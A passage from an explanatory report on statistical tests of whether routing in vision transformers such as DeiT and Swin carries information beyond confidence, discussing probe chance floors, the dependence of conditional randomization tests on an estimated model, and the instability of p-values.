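| DeiT | 0.0102 | −0.0027 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The repaired comparison with zeros missed the weaker signal every time, apparently because the extra inputs made the probe harder to fit. In the Swin setting, the planted signal of 0.0049 nats raised the mean gain by 0.0050, so the probe was using nearly all of it. But without any signal the mean gain was −0.0090, so zero was the wrong chance floor. The shuffled copies in the conditional test make the probe equally hard to fit, so they give the right floor.

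The original, accuracy-based comparison with zeros was no better at finding the signal. In the Swin setting, it showed a gain in 16 of 20 runs with the weaker signal, but also in 11 of 20 runs with no signal.

Signals in real routing may be harder to recover than these. The companion study kept the real routing values and simulated labels that depended on them. At a signal strength of 0.010 nats, its neural probes recovered only 24 to 59% of the available gain. The probes' failure to beat confidence on the real labels therefore does not rule out a small contribution from routing.

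### Dependence on the estimated model

Berrett and colleagues prove that the conditional test is exact if *q* is the true distribution. If *q* is only an estimate, the false positive rate can exceed the intended level by at most the *total variation distance* between the estimated and true distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If it is 0.03, a 5% test gives false positives at most 8% of the time.

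This distance applies to the whole data set, so small errors add up over thousands of examples. The bound is most useful when far more data is available for estimating *q* than for the test. Berrett and colleagues had 149,912 bicycle rides for the model and 7,346 for the test, whereas Liang and colleagues had 5,000 pictures for each. The low false positive rate that Liang and colleagues found on the known-answer null is reassuring, but they measured it on six networks with one kind of label model.

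The test has to assume some model. Berrett and colleagues cite a proof by Shah and Peters that, for continuous data, no test can control false positives for every possible distribution and still have useful power to detect any real effect.

On the real labels, the conditional test found evidence that routing adds information in 12 of the 176 combinations, all from DeiT networks that reweight earlier layers. Liang and colleagues also tried two other models of routing. Eight of the 12 results held under both, and four held under neither. Both alternatives described the routing less well than the original model, so the four failures do not prove those results false. None of the 12 met the further requirement that real routing also beat random noise in at least two of the networks that had passed.

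Individual *p*-values were less stable than these totals. On the known-answer null, changing how the neural probe chose its weights only reduced the false positives from 30 to 22 in 1,920, but just four evaluations were false positives both times. Liang and colleagues also doubled the number of swapping rounds for one real network. If 50 rounds had been enough, no *p*-value should have moved by more than 1/80. Nine of the 16 moved more than that, one of them from 0.0875 to 0.2375, and one of the eight tests changed from not significant to significant.
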